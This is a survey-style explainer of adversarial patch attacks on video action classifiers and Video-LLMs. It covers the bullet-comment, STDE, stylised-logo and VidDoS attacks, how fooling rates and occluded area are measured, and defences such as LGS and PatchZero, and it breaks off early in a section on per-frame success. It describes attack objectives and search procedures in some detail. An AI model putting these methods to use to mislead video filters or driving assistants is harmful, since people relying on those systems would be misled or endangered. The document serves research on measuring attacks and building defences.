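# Adversarial patch attacks on video understanding models and how their success is measured

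## How video models read a clip and what an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image or video that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misread the whole picture. It can be a printed sticker in front of a camera or a square pasted into a video file. Most patches are plainly visible. For example, a viewer may see someone washing dishes, with an odd coloured square in the corner, while the model may output "playing billiards".

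Researchers first built patches against models that sort photographs into categories. They have since attacked models that name the action in a video and models that answer questions about a video in sentences. Wrong categories are easy to count, but wrong sentences are harder to judge, because an answer can be reworded without changing its meaning, or can change meaning without getting closer to what the attacker wanted. The meaning of a success rate therefore depends on how the model gets from a clip to an answer and on what the attacker was free to change.

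### From frames to a label

Suppose the clip lasts ten seconds and shows a person washing dishes. An action classifier is a model that picks one label for it from a fixed list. It works on a short run of frames. Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026), in *LeVJEPA*, use 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels and cut each frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 squares per frame and 3,136 for the clip. The model turns each square into a token, a list of numbers on which all later steps operate. (Computer-vision papers call these squares "patches" too. They have nothing to do with the adversarial kind.)

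An encoder, which is a large neural network, then recomputes every token several times as a mixture of itself and other tokens. A patch in one corner can therefore alter the features of squares that the attacker never touched. If the encoder uses two-way attention, a patch in the last frame can also alter the features of the first. This cannot happen in LeVJEPA, where the tokens of a frame draw only on that frame and earlier ones.

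The classifier needs one list of numbers for the clip, not 3,136. The simplest way to get it is to average all the tokens:

z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N) / N

Attentive pooling instead uses a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one and depend on the tokens. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) describes it as a single trained query that condenses all the features into one token. A patch covering 2% of the squares directly supplies 2% of the sum under plain averaging, but its share can be much larger under attentive pooling if the attacker has found a pattern whose features match the query. A final layer turns z into one score per label, and the model picks the label with the highest score.

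A longer video goes through this process several times. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) averages the scores over several clips from the same video, using eight positions in time and three crops of the frame for the action dataset Kinetics-400. The facial-expression study tested both adding up the class probabilities of its 16-frame clips and predicting a class for each clip, then tallying the predictions. The choice can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose there are three clips and two possible labels, and the right label gets probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and, in the one clip with a patch, 0.1. Adding the probabilities gives 1.3 for the right label and 1.7 for the wrong one, so the attack succeeds, but it fails under a tally because the right label wins by two votes to one.

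### From frames to text

A Video-LLM is a language model that takes encoded video frames as input and answers questions about them or describes them in text. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) write its output as y = h(g(V_S), q), where V_S is the set of frames the system samples from the video, q is the user's question, g is the visual part of the model and h is the language model.

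A video model first samples frames from the clip. Some systems take frames at fixed intervals, some drop frames that look alike, and some score frames for their relevance to the question. In the experiments of *From Overhead to Memory* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL received two frames a second, up to a maximum of 768. At that rate, the dishwashing clip becomes 20 frames. The model in *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) takes between 1 and 16 frames a second, depending on how much motion there is. Because the number of frames is capped, those taken from a long video are further apart. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026) points out that 256 frames from a one-hour video lie 14 seconds apart. A patch that appears for five seconds of that hour may never enter the model.

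Next, Qwen3-VL's encoder processes the clip much as the classifier's does, but no pooling step reduces it to a single list of numbers. A small network merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and the system puts a time in plain text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). Zhao and colleagues count about 3,000 visual tokens for 32 frames.

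They also found that eight of the 16 open models they inspected, including Qwen3-VL, encode frames in pairs and use nearly identical filters for the two frames. The encoder in effect receives the sum of the two pictures. They did not study attacks, but this implies that a patch appearing in only one frame of a pair reaches the encoder as a half-strength overlay on whatever the other frame shows at that spot.

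Many systems then apply token compression, which merges or drops some visual tokens before they reach the language model. The language model receives the remaining tokens together with the question. It writes the answer one piece of text at a time, computing a probability for each possible next piece from the visual tokens, the question and the text so far. Changing one word near the start therefore affects everything after it. The model has no fixed list of answers to choose from, and different wordings can be correct for the same clip, such as "a man washes dishes" and "someone is cleaning plates".

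The two kinds of model can share an encoder. Assran and colleagues used V-JEPA 2 for action classification and, through a small connecting network, to provide visual input to a language model. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that larger systems inherit the known weaknesses of the encoders they are built on. A patch that fools a classifier could therefore plausibly disturb a Video-LLM with the same encoder, but this doesn't establish what text the Video-LLM would produce.

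### The patch as a formula

Write x for the original clip, d for the content of the patch and M for a mask, which is 1 wherever the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The attacked clip is

x_adv = (1 − M) × x + M × d

where × multiplies the values position by position. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, define video patches in this way. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel survives untouched. Where it is 1 the original disappears and d takes its place.

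A frame of four grey pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, can illustrate this. For comparison, the last row shows full-frame noise, which changes every pixel by a small amount, here at most 0.03.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mask M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Content d | any | any | 1.00 | any | |
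| With patch | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| With full-frame noise | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

In a video, the mask has an entry for every pixel of every frame, so it determines when and where the patch appears. Jiang and colleagues use this to put patches in selected frames only.

A patch attack can change pixels by any amount but only within a small area, while a noise attack can change every pixel but only slightly. These limits can't be converted into each other, so a result for noise can't be assumed to hold for patches. Jiang and colleagues note that many defences that stop noise fail against patches.

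*VidDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect patches to work better than scattered noise on video. Video-LLMs average features over space and time, which tends to cancel small scattered changes. In the table, the noise leaves the average at 0.50, while the patch moves it to 0.60. This is a toy case, since real models average features rather than raw pixels, and a skilled attacker can choose noise that does not cancel.

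Their experiment is consistent with this. Tang and colleagues tried to make a Video-LLM produce needlessly long answers about dashcam clips. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's answers had 28.4 tokens (pieces of text) on clean clips. Two noise attacks adapted from work on still images raised this to 31.0 and 32.5, while the patch raised it to 333.5. But they also wrote a new training objective for video, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the patch's shape.

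### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack on a classifier F succeeds when the model gives any wrong label for the adversarial video, so that F(x_adv) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. The fooling rate is the share of videos the model had classified correctly for which this happens. A targeted attack succeeds only when F(x_adv) equals the label that the attacker chose. Jain and colleagues formulate the untargeted attack as maximizing the output's distance from the correct answer, and the targeted attack as minimizing its distance from the chosen answer. When the output is text, both kinds of attack also need a rule for deciding whether two answers count as the same.

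Attackers also differ in what they can learn from the model:

- With full access, they can compute gradients, which show for each pixel how a slight change would move the output. This is the white-box setting.
- With access to scores, they can submit altered clips and watch the model's confidence rise or fall.
- With access to final outputs only, they learn the winning label and nothing else.

The last two are forms of black-box access. Some attackers who cannot see inside a model build the patch on other models and hope it also works on the target. Jain and colleagues also describe a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows one component, often a publicly available encoder. A high success rate with gradients shows that a weakness exists, but it is much weaker evidence that an outsider could find it.

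Jiang and colleagues studied the hardest case, in which the attacker sees only the model's final label. Their method starts from altered clips that already fool the classifier, varies the position of the patches and the choice of frames, and keeps variants that still fool it while covering less of the clip. For d they used footage from another video, which in a targeted attack shows the target action. This makes the search easier, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, because if a large enough piece of a billiards video covers a surfing video, "billiards" is a fair description of part of what is on screen.

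### From printed stickers to video

Early attacks altered one picture at a time. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single pattern of faint noise could make classifiers mislabel most natural images. An ordinary attack only has to work on one input. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) defines a universal perturbation as one fixed change that, when applied to all inputs, causes errors on a large fraction of them.

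In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a universal attack that worked as a printed sticker. The image classifier VGG16 labelled their photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. *PatchCleanser* (2021) credits them with the first adversarial patch. A method called LaVAN appeared at about the same time but worked only on digital images. Brown and colleagues argue that a classifier learns to go by the most salient item in a picture because it must give one label even when there are several items, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. As a control, they inserted a picture of an actual toaster, which was much less effective than the patch.

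A sticker must keep working when the camera moves. Brown and colleagues therefore searched for the patch p that maximises an average:

E[ log Pr(target label | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

A is the picture produced by changing the size or rotation of patch p by t, then placing it on image x at location l. E is the average over random images, locations and changes. Averaging over images makes the patch universal, and averaging over locations and changes makes it robust. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this technique and called it expectation over transformation. A wider range of viewing conditions generally requires a larger change to the object.

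Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle whose whole surface pattern they had optimised so that a classifier would label it a rifle, which makes the pattern neither a patch nor full-frame noise. They took 100 still photographs of the turtle from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82 of them as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong class and 2 as a kind of turtle. The success rate is therefore 82% as a targeted attack and 98% as an untargeted one.

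A year later, *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018) extended the attack to video by putting one universal border around every frame of every clip, with full access to the classifier. On UCF101, a dataset of 101 human actions, a border four pixels wide cut accuracy from 85.95% to 2.05%, while a border of random noise left it at 79.74%. The border sits outside the picture and hides none of it, but adds about 15% to the area of a 112 by 112 pixel frame.

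There was still little work on video. In 2023 Jiang and colleagues knew of only one earlier patch attack on video recognition, which disguised the patch as viewer comments drifting across the screen (they did not count the border). VidDoS applied the universal patch to Video-LLMs, putting the same square in the same place in every frame. Most work in the wider field continues to be on still images. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses, of which 58 involve images or video but only 4 specifically target video.

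### Comparing texts with numbers

When the output is a sentence, researchers need a way to tell how far it has moved. Many use text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained encoder assigns to a text, and the training is meant to place texts with similar meanings close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. With two, each text is an arrow on a sheet of paper, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

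cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose the caption for the clean dishwashing clip has the embedding a = (3, 4), and the caption after an attack has the embedding b = (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. A third text at (−4, 3) is at a right angle to a and scores (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0 against it, while one at (−3, −4) points the opposite way and scores −1. Length doesn't affect the score, so (6, 8), which points the same way as a, scores 1. The meaning of a real score of 0.96 depends on the encoder, because encoders differ in how they spread texts over the scale.

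The models also use the same calculation internally. Some of the frame samplers that Zhu and colleagues describe compute an embedding for each frame and discard frames with high cosine similarity to another frame. Multimodal models embed images and texts in a shared space, so an image's embedding can be close to a sentence's. Jain and colleagues list this space as one of the weak points, since an attacker can craft an image whose embedding is close to that of an unrelated text.

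### Four places where a change can occur

An attack on the dishwashing clip can produce a change in four places. The pixels change if the mask contains at least one 1 and the new content differs from the old. The model's internal features may change if the sampler picks a frame with the patch in it and compression does not discard the result. The output may change if the shift in the features is large enough to change the label or the next word. Finally, the output can affect what happens next, such as when a filter lets a forbidden video through or a driver gets bad advice.

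An attack can change a model's features a lot without changing the label "washing dishes". It can also reword a caption completely and leave it correct, so nobody who relies on it is harmed. But even a correct answer can cause harm if it takes too long. In the dashcam experiment by Tang and colleagues, the attack made answers longer, and the average time to produce one rose from 1.12 to 9.38 seconds. Based on simulated driving streams, they argue that such a delay could keep a driver from taking over in time.

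## Wrong labels: fooling rate, covered area and controls

An action classifier gives each clip one label, so it is easy to see whether an attack changed the label but harder to tell why. A patch may turn "washing dishes" into "playing billiards" because it covers the sink, shows part of a billiards video, or has a pattern that produces misleading features. Studies of video patches usually report the fooling rate, the occluded area, how much of that area overlaps salient regions of the picture, and the number of queries. None of these measurements distinguishes between the possible causes, and each can look good even when the attack is weak.

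### What the four numbers measure

The fooling rate counts only clips that the model labelled correctly before the attack. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) defines its attack success rate in the same way. If a model gets 80 of 100 clips right before an attack and 20 after it, accuracy falls by 60 percentage points, but the fooling rate is 60/80, or 75%. This difference matters most for weak models. *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports fooling the network LRCN on 99.0% of the clips tested from HMDB-51, a dataset of 51 human movements. But LRCN labels only 37.42% of HMDB-51 clips correctly, and the 99.0% covers only clips that it labelled correctly before the attack.

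The occluded area adds up the mask over all frames:

occluded area = pixels under the patch in all frames / (frames × height × width)

In a 16-frame clip, a covered area of 4% can mean a patch over 4% of every frame or over 64% of a single frame. The formula also counts a half-transparent pixel the same as an opaque one.

To measure the salient area, software first estimates which parts of a frame would catch a viewer's eye. Chen and colleagues define the measure as the average percentage occluded "in the salient region", which could mean a percentage of the whole clip or of the salient region alone. In their main experiment, the total occluded area was 7.5% and the salient occluded area was 2.5%. On the first reading, a third of the patch lay on salient parts. On the second, 97.5% of the salient region stayed clear. Either way, the software estimates what draws human attention, and a classifier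 may rely on something else, such as the sea behind a surfer.

The query count is the average number of times the attacker runs the model on a trial clip. It can be hard to interpret because it includes failed attacks, which may run to the query limit or stop early. Jiang and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per clip in their untargeted tests. An attack that disguises the patch as a watermark fooled C3D, an older convolutional video network, on 10 of 101 clips and averaged 9,090 queries. If all 91 failures ran to the limit, they account for 910,000 of the roughly 918,000 queries, and each success took only about 800. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LogoStyleFool*, tried a targeted version of the same attack with a limit of 300,000. It averaged 824 queries but fooled only 2% of the clips, because the search had usually settled on a poor solution and stopped.

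Fooling rate, query count and occluded area are meaningful only when considered together. An attacker who replaced the whole dishwashing clip with a billiards clip would reach a fooling rate of 100% after one query, but the occluded area would also be 100%. A one-pixel patch would cover very little of the frame and rarely change the label.

### Comments that drift across the picture

On some video sites, viewers' comments float over the picture from right to left. Chen and colleagues used such comments as the patch. An image-captioning model writes the text of the comments by describing the first frame. The text is white and moves one pixel to the left per frame. To mislead the video model, the attacker adjusts only each comment's horizontal and vertical starting position and its opacity, which ranges from about half to full. With four comments, the attacker sets twelve numbers.

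A small neural network proposes values for these numbers, 500 sets at a time, and learns from the classifier's confidence scores. It receives the reward

r = log(1 − p) − λ × overlap

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, overlap measures how far the comments cover one another, and λ is 0.001. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the first term rises from −2.3 to −0.7. The attack ends when it finds a set of comments that fools the classifier without any overlap. If a batch contains several, it keeps the one that covers the least salient area.

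The study compared this attack with two simpler methods. One placed the comments at random, with as many tries as the learned search. The other used the same kind of search to place a plain white square. Each table cell gives the fooling rate, with the covered area in brackets.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Comments, random | Comments, learned | White square, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
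| UCF101, C3D | 85.88% | 68.8% (9.0%) | 90.1% (7.5%) | 73.3% (16.9%) |
| UCF101, LRCN | 64.92% | 97.4% (8.6%) | 99.5% (5.5%) | 97.4% (14.0%) |
| UCF101, I3D-Slow | 63.39% | 89.6% (8.2%) | 96.5% (5.8%) | 92.1% (14.6%) |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 59.95% | 83.3% (8.8%) | 91.2% (6.4%) | 92.2% (13.5%) |
| HMDB-51, LRCN | 37.42% | 93.9% (8.0%) | 99.0% (4.8%) | 96.9% (12.1%) |
| HMDB-51, I3D-Slow | 34.90% | 98.0% (7.8%) | 99.0% (4.8%) | 100.0% (11.5%) |

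Learning raised the fooling rate by 21 percentage points against C3D on UCF101, but by only two against LRCN on the same dataset. Random placement stayed below 80% only in the case with the most accurate classifier, so the very high rates elsewhere may be due as much to weak classifiers as to a strong attack. Even the white square, which has no pattern and shows no action, fooled the networks on at least 73.3% of clips.

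The rule against overlap also affects the fooling rate, because the study counts an attack as a failure if its comments overlap, even when the classifier is fooled. In a tuning experiment on C3D, going from four comments to six raised the occluded area from 7.3% to 10.0% but lowered the fooling rate from 79.2% to 73.3%. More comments overlap more often, so the drop doesn't show that extra text makes the clip easier to classify.

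### What many tries can achieve

The random baseline had thousands of attempts per clip. Suppose that each random placement has the same small chance q of fooling the model and that the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of n tries works is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 tries, 63.2% after 1,000 and 98.6% after 4,273, the average number of queries in the C3D experiment on UCF101. To reach 68.8% in 4,273 tries, a placement needs to work only about once in 3,700 times. For LRCN, reaching 97.4% in 1,673 tries requires a placement to work about once in 460 times.

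A 68.8% fooling rate after thousands of tries could have very different practical meanings, depending on how difficulty varies between clips. At one extreme, all clips are equally hard, and ordinary viewer comments would almost never disturb C3D. At the other, nearly any placement fools C3D on 68.8% of the clips and no placement works on the rest, so ordinary comments would disturb it constantly. Clips do vary in difficulty, and the fooling rate on the first random try would distinguish the two cases.

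Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureFool*, come close to reporting such a figure. They list an attack that builds patches by random search with a query count of one, so it could not try several patches and keep the best. It fooled C3D on 62% of UCF101 clips, but the patches were probably not small. The study also reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 4.30 decibels. This ratio measures how far the altered video is from the original, and 4.30 decibels corresponds to a mean squared change of about 0.37 for pixel values from 0 to 1. No value can change by more than 1, so at least about 37% of the values must have changed if the measure covers the whole clip. A patch over 5% of the clip could not lower the ratio below 13 decibels.

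Later studies re-ran the bullet-comment attack as a baseline, including *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024). All the results below are for untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF101 clips.

| Study | Fooling rate | Occluded area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 90.1% | 7.5% | 4,273 |
| Jiang and colleagues, confidence scores | 70.9% | 6.9% | 4,222 |
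| Jiang and colleagues, labels only | 59.4% | 6.3% | 4,821 |
| Cao and colleagues | 83% | 7.5% | 4,612 |
| Tang, Cao and colleagues | 94% | 7.3% | 2,228 |
| Tang, Xiao and colleagues | 72% | – | 3,968 |

When the attacker can see the model's scores, reported fooling rates for the same attack on the same type of network range from 70.9% to 94%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, because with 100 clips and a true rate of 83%, about 95% of results should fall within seven points of that rate. The teams used different query limits and samples, and separately trained copies of C3D. Results varied even within the original study, where the final settings fooled C3D on 80.2% of the 101 tuning clips and 90.1% of the 202 test clips. A ten-point lead over an attack from another paper is therefore weak evidence of a better attack, unless one team ran both under the same conditions.

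### A patch that succeeds first and shrinks later

The bullet-comment attack starts with a correctly classified clip and searches for a way to fool the classifier. In STDE (spatial-temporal differential evolution), the label-only attack by Jiang and colleagues, the initial patch of target-video footage already fools the classifier, and the attack then shrinks it.

STDE keeps a pool of 15 candidates. A candidate consists of a rectangle for each frame and a list of the frames that actually carry one. Each candidate has a cost g, and lower is better. For a targeted attack it is

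g = number of changed pixels − λ × overlap between frames, if the model gives the target label

g = ∞, if it does not

The overlap term favours rectangles that stay in about the same place from frame to frame. To make a new candidate, STDE moves the corners of the best rectangle by the difference between two other candidates. For example, if the best rectangle has a corner at (10, 20) and the other two have the same corner at (14, 22) and (11, 20), the new corner is at (13, 22). The new candidate has a patch in a frame only if the best candidate and at least one of the other two have a patch there. STDE then makes small random changes to the new candidate, which replaces the worst one in the pool if it has a lower objective value.

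STDE's cost function is infinite for any candidate that fails to fool the model, so such a candidate cannot enter the pool. This means that STDE always succeeds once it has found its starting candidates. Finding them is easy because the experiments use target videos that the model classifies correctly, and a patch over the whole clip would turn it into the target video. In the main experiments, STDE fooled every network on every clip, with and without a target.

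A variant of the experiment supports this reading. It used the same search on bullet comments, which cannot grow to cover the clip. The untargeted fooling rate on C3D was 65.3% for white comments and 60.4% for comments filled with target footage.

For STDE itself, the informative result is the area. The table gives the average share of the clip that the final patch covered.

| Dataset and network | Untargeted | Targeted |
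|---|---|---|
| UCF101, C3D | 4.06% | 18.70% |
| UCF101, Non-local | 0.70% | 9.33% |
| UCF101, TPN | 3.64% | 9.41% |
| Kinetics-400, C3D | 2.06% | 26.10% |
| Kinetics-400, Non-local | 1.03% | 7.02% |
| Kinetics-400, TPN | 6.14% | 20.00% |

Patches covered about 3% of the clip on average to cause any wrong label, and about 15% to cause a chosen one. Cao and colleagues object that a targeted patch over 18.7% of the clip removes much of what the video shows. Coverage may also vary widely around the average, since a patch could cover 1% of an easy clip and 20% of a hard one.

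This makes comparisons with other attacks unfair. Jiang and colleagues set the rival attacks to roughly the same average area, and on C3D with UCF101 the best rival under the label-only rule fooled 59.4% of clips. But STDE can use smaller patches on easy clips and larger ones on hard clips while keeping the same average, and a rival with a fixed size of 5% cannot. A fairer comparison would report the share of clips each attack fools with patches of at most 1%, 2%, 5% and so on.

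STDE used between 1,800 and 2,798 queries on average for untargeted attacks and between 2,700 and 8,310 for targeted ones. It used them mostly to shrink a patch that already succeeded, whereas in most attacks the query count measures how many queries were needed to succeed at all.

When random noise or blocks of one colour replaced the footage, untargeted attacks on C3D still worked but needed about five percentage points more area. Targeted attacks could not start, because no patch of noise or plain colour produced the target label. STDE therefore needs particular content only when the attacker chooses the label. Footage from YouTube worked about as well as footage from the dataset, with areas of 4.28% and 19.00% on C3D.

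### Tests against defences

Chen et al. and Jiang et al. both tested a defence called Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), which weakens parts of a picture that have unusually sharp local changes. Its inventors designed it for still images, and both teams applied it to each frame. On UCF101, LGS reduced the fooling rate of the bullet comments from 90.1% to 67.9% against C3D, from 99.5% to 81.7% against LRCN and from 96.5% to 84.7% against I3D-Slow. The white square's fooling rate fell more in two of the three cases. Against C3D, it fell from 73.3% to 54.2%.

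STDE still fooled the networks on every clip in the untargeted tests with LGS. A second defence, which treats the patch as a visible watermark and tries to remove it, lowered the rate only once, to 98% for the Non-local network. Since STDE can use a larger patch to overcome a defence, the patch's area is a better test of the defence than the fooling rate. Under LGS, the untargeted patch shrank from 4.06% to 2.96% of the clip on C3D and from 3.64% to 2.64% on TPN, which means the networks had become easier to fool. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the defences damage the clean video and so help the attacker.

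For this reason, a defence test needs a run without any patch. If LGS alone makes the classifier mistake dishwashing for cooking, the error may be wrongly attributed to the attack. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) includes this check. Its defence detects patch pixels and replaces them with the dataset's mean colour. On unpatched UCF101 clips, accuracy stayed at 94.55%. Under attacks that took the defence into account, it was between 73.27% and 82.67%, whereas ordinary video compression left it between 0.99% and 21.29%.

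Tang, Cao and colleagues averaged the fooling rates of targeted and untargeted attacks when they tested defences, which makes the results hard to interpret. Without a defence, the watermark attack fooled C3D on 2% of UCF101 clips when targeted and 69% when untargeted, an average of 35.5%. With a defence that shuffles the frames, the average was 58.5%. To reach that average, the targeted rate would have had to rise from 2% to at least 17%, even if every untargeted attack had succeeded. Either shuffling helped the attacker a great deal, or the two averages refer to different sets of clips.

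Certified defences avoid this difficulty by proving that no patch up to a given size can change the label. *CertMask* (2025) gives such a proof for still images and mentions video as future work.

### Does the patch hide, show or mislead?

A control patch has the same size and position as the adversarial patch but unoptimised content. Different controls test for different causes of a wrong label.

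| Suspected cause | Control patch | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| The patch hides evidence | One plain colour | The label changes about as often |
| The patch shows another class | Ordinary footage of the target class and of a third class | Each kind of footage produces its own label |
| The pattern misleads | Random noise, or the patch's pixels in shuffled order | The label changes much less often |

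The causes can also combine. A patch may cover the sink and contain a misleading pattern, and neither may be enough without the other.

The defence experiment by Xu and colleagues includes a good test of how much a patch's effect comes from hiding part of the picture. MARS, a convolutional classifier, labelled 191 of 202 UCF101 clips correctly. The researchers then used the model's gradients to optimise a patch covering 10% of each frame, at a random place that stayed the same throughout the clip. MARS got 8 clips right under one attack and none under a stronger one. When they filled the same areas with the mean colour instead, it got 188 right. Covering a tenth of the picture therefore reduced the number of correct labels by 3, while the optimised patterns reduced it by at least 183.

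A patch can cause a wrong label by hiding the main object. In one clip, the defence correctly painted over a patch that lay on the main object, but the classifier still changed its label from "blow dry hair" to "haircut".

By contrast, white squares in the bullet-comment study fooled C3D on 73.3% of clips. Much of this gap probably arises because the search in that study tried thousands of positions and opacities for each clip, while the PatchZero experiment placed its patches at random. Such a search will often find a place where a white square changes the label. The squares were also larger, at 16.9% of the clip, and pure white, and the network was different. A control at the attacker's chosen place therefore tests the content of the patch, and a second control at a random place is needed to test the choice of place.

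Adversarial framing places its border outside the picture, so hidden content cannot explain the wrong labels. Besides the four-pixel border and its random-noise control, Żołna and colleagues tested a black border and other widths. The table shows accuracy on UCF101, where the classifier reached 85.95% without a border. The added area is relative to the original frame of 112 by 112 pixels.

| Border width | Added area | Black | Random noise | Optimised |
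|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 3.6% | 84.94% | 82.57% | 65.77% |
| 2 pixels | 7.3% | 84.73% | 80.53% | 22.12% |
| 3 pixels | 11.0% | 84.75% | 81.11% | 9.45% |
| 4 pixels | 14.8% | 84.59% | 79.74% | 2.05% |

Adding a plain black border has an effect of about one percentage point, and the effect of a noise border is a few points larger. Nearly all the damage comes from the optimised pattern, and it grows quickly as the border widens, while the results for the controls hardly change. The attack used the same border on every clip, so its effect cannot come from a chance match with a particular video.

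Even here, misleading patterns can be hard to separate from real content. On still images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the border usually caused the classifier to label the image "maypole". The authors suspect that a border can easily resemble a maypole because maypoles are so colourful. A viewer would not see a maypole in the border, but the two may share some colours and stripes. Brown and colleagues' sticker experiment controlled for this problem with a picture of a real toaster.

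An attacker can also leave the original frames alone and add new ones. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added a few frames with a text such as "thanks for watching" to the end of the clip and altered only those frames. They attribute much of the success to the added frames themselves, which push all clips closer to the point where the label changes. The right control is therefore the clip with the same closing text but no adversarial changes. Using the original clip as the control would count the text's effect as part of the effect of the adversarial changes.

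The most obvious explanation for STDE's targeted results is that its patch consists of footage from the target class. This is consistent with a comparison of two attacks that each saw only labels and covered 25% of the clip. The one that used target footage got the chosen label from C3D on 82.1% of UCF101 clips, while the one that assembled its patch from small squares by random search did so on 3.96%. However, the two searches also differed in other ways. Tang, Cao and colleagues found that the random-search attack, when guided by confidence scores, reached the chosen label on 57% of clips while covering only 4.98% of the clip. Patterns without any target footage can therefore produce a chosen label, but they are very hard to find when the model returns only its final answer.

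In the targeted version of STDE's comment variants, comments filled with target footage produced the chosen label on 24 of 101 clips, and plain white comments did so on 18. Both covered 23.4% of the clip. Most of that modest success therefore needed no target footage. The simplest control, placing a piece of target footage at random without any search, is missing. If it produced the target label as often as the final patch does, Jiang and colleagues' result would be little evidence of adversarial weakness.

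Stylised logos combine all these elements. The attack, described by Cao and colleagues and by Tang, Cao and colleagues, first searches for a small abstract image that the classifier assigns to the target class when it fills the frame. It then repaints a company logo in the colours and textures of that image. A learned search picks the logo, style, size and position, and penalises logos that are large or far from a corner. Finally, the attack changes the pixels inside the logo until it succeeds or reaches its query limit.

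In the newer study, choosing and placing the logo made C3D mislabel 80% of UCF101 clips, but produced a chosen label on only 11%. The last stage, which changes pixels, raised these rates to 96% and 65%, with about 5% of the clip covered. With random styles instead of selected ones, the final rates were 92% and 31%. Selecting the style therefore adds little to an untargeted attack but roughly doubles the success of a targeted one. Most of the targeted successes also depend on the pixel changes, which a viewer would not recognise as part of any action.

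These variants still include a search for the best place and the final pixel changes, so they do not show the effect of an ordinary logo. Measuring that would require a test with the logo in its original colours, at the same size and place. Broadcasters often put logos in the corners of videos, and if an unaltered one fooled the classifier on half the clips, the result would show that the classifier is fragile more than that adversarial patterns are effective.

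### Do the results hold for current networks?

The classifiers in these patch experiments are old by 2026 standards. C3D, I3D, TPN and MARS are convolutional, so they compute each feature from a small neighbourhood of pixels and frames. The Non-local network adds connections between distant points, and LRCN adds a recurrent network that processes the frames in order. Current video classifiers are mostly transformers, in which attention can spread a patch's influence across the whole clip in a single step. That could make them more vulnerable, or they could learn to ignore a region that doesn't fit the rest.

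Recent work does not settle this. Plinskiy and colleagues assembled 30 video classifiers, including many transformers, and 14 attacks, but most of the attacks add full-frame noise and none uses a localised patch. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses full-frame noise to attack large pretrained video models and the systems built on them. The 2025 comparison by Tang, Xiao and colleagues includes patches, but tests them on the older convolutional models C3D and I3D.

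Newer models were not always harder to fool in the noise tests. On 100 Kinetics-400 clips, Plinskiy and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 66.02% for the transformer VideoMAEv2 and 54.91% for TSM, an older convolutional network. UniFormerV2, the most accurate model on clean clips, had a rate of 68.89%. TAdaFormer, another transformer, had the lowest rate, 49.50%.

An attack made for an old network may also fail on a new one. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) includes a test of non-patch attacks built on a convolutional network and then tried on others. One attack succeeded on 99% of clips on the original network and 96.5% on a related one, but only 6.75% on the transformer TimeSformer and 10.75% on Video Swin, also a transformer. The best attack in the comparison reached 39.5% and 35.5% on these transformers.

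In tests on still images, *Vision Transformers* (2025) transferred patches from convolutional networks to transformers and counted how often the model missed a person. The rate ranged from 40.04% to over 99%. For one transformer, it was 66.40% when the model was trained on the standard ImageNet collection and 40.04% when it was trained on a larger version. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) describes how LaVAN, one of the first patch attacks, produced chosen labels with patches that covered about 2% of the image, away from the salient parts. A comparable experiment on video transformers would put an optimised patch, a plain patch and a piece of ordinary footage in the same place on the same clips.

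## Success over time: frames, clips and lasting errors

A fooling rate gives one verdict per clip. This suits a classifier that reads a short clip once, but a driving assistant answers repeatedly as the road changes, and a patch may mislead it at some moments and not at others. Studies of such systems use three measures:

- Per-frame success is the share of frames on which the attack succeeds.
- Per-clip success is a yes or no for the whole clip, under some rule for combining the frames.
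- Run length is the largest number of frames in a row on which the attack succeeds.

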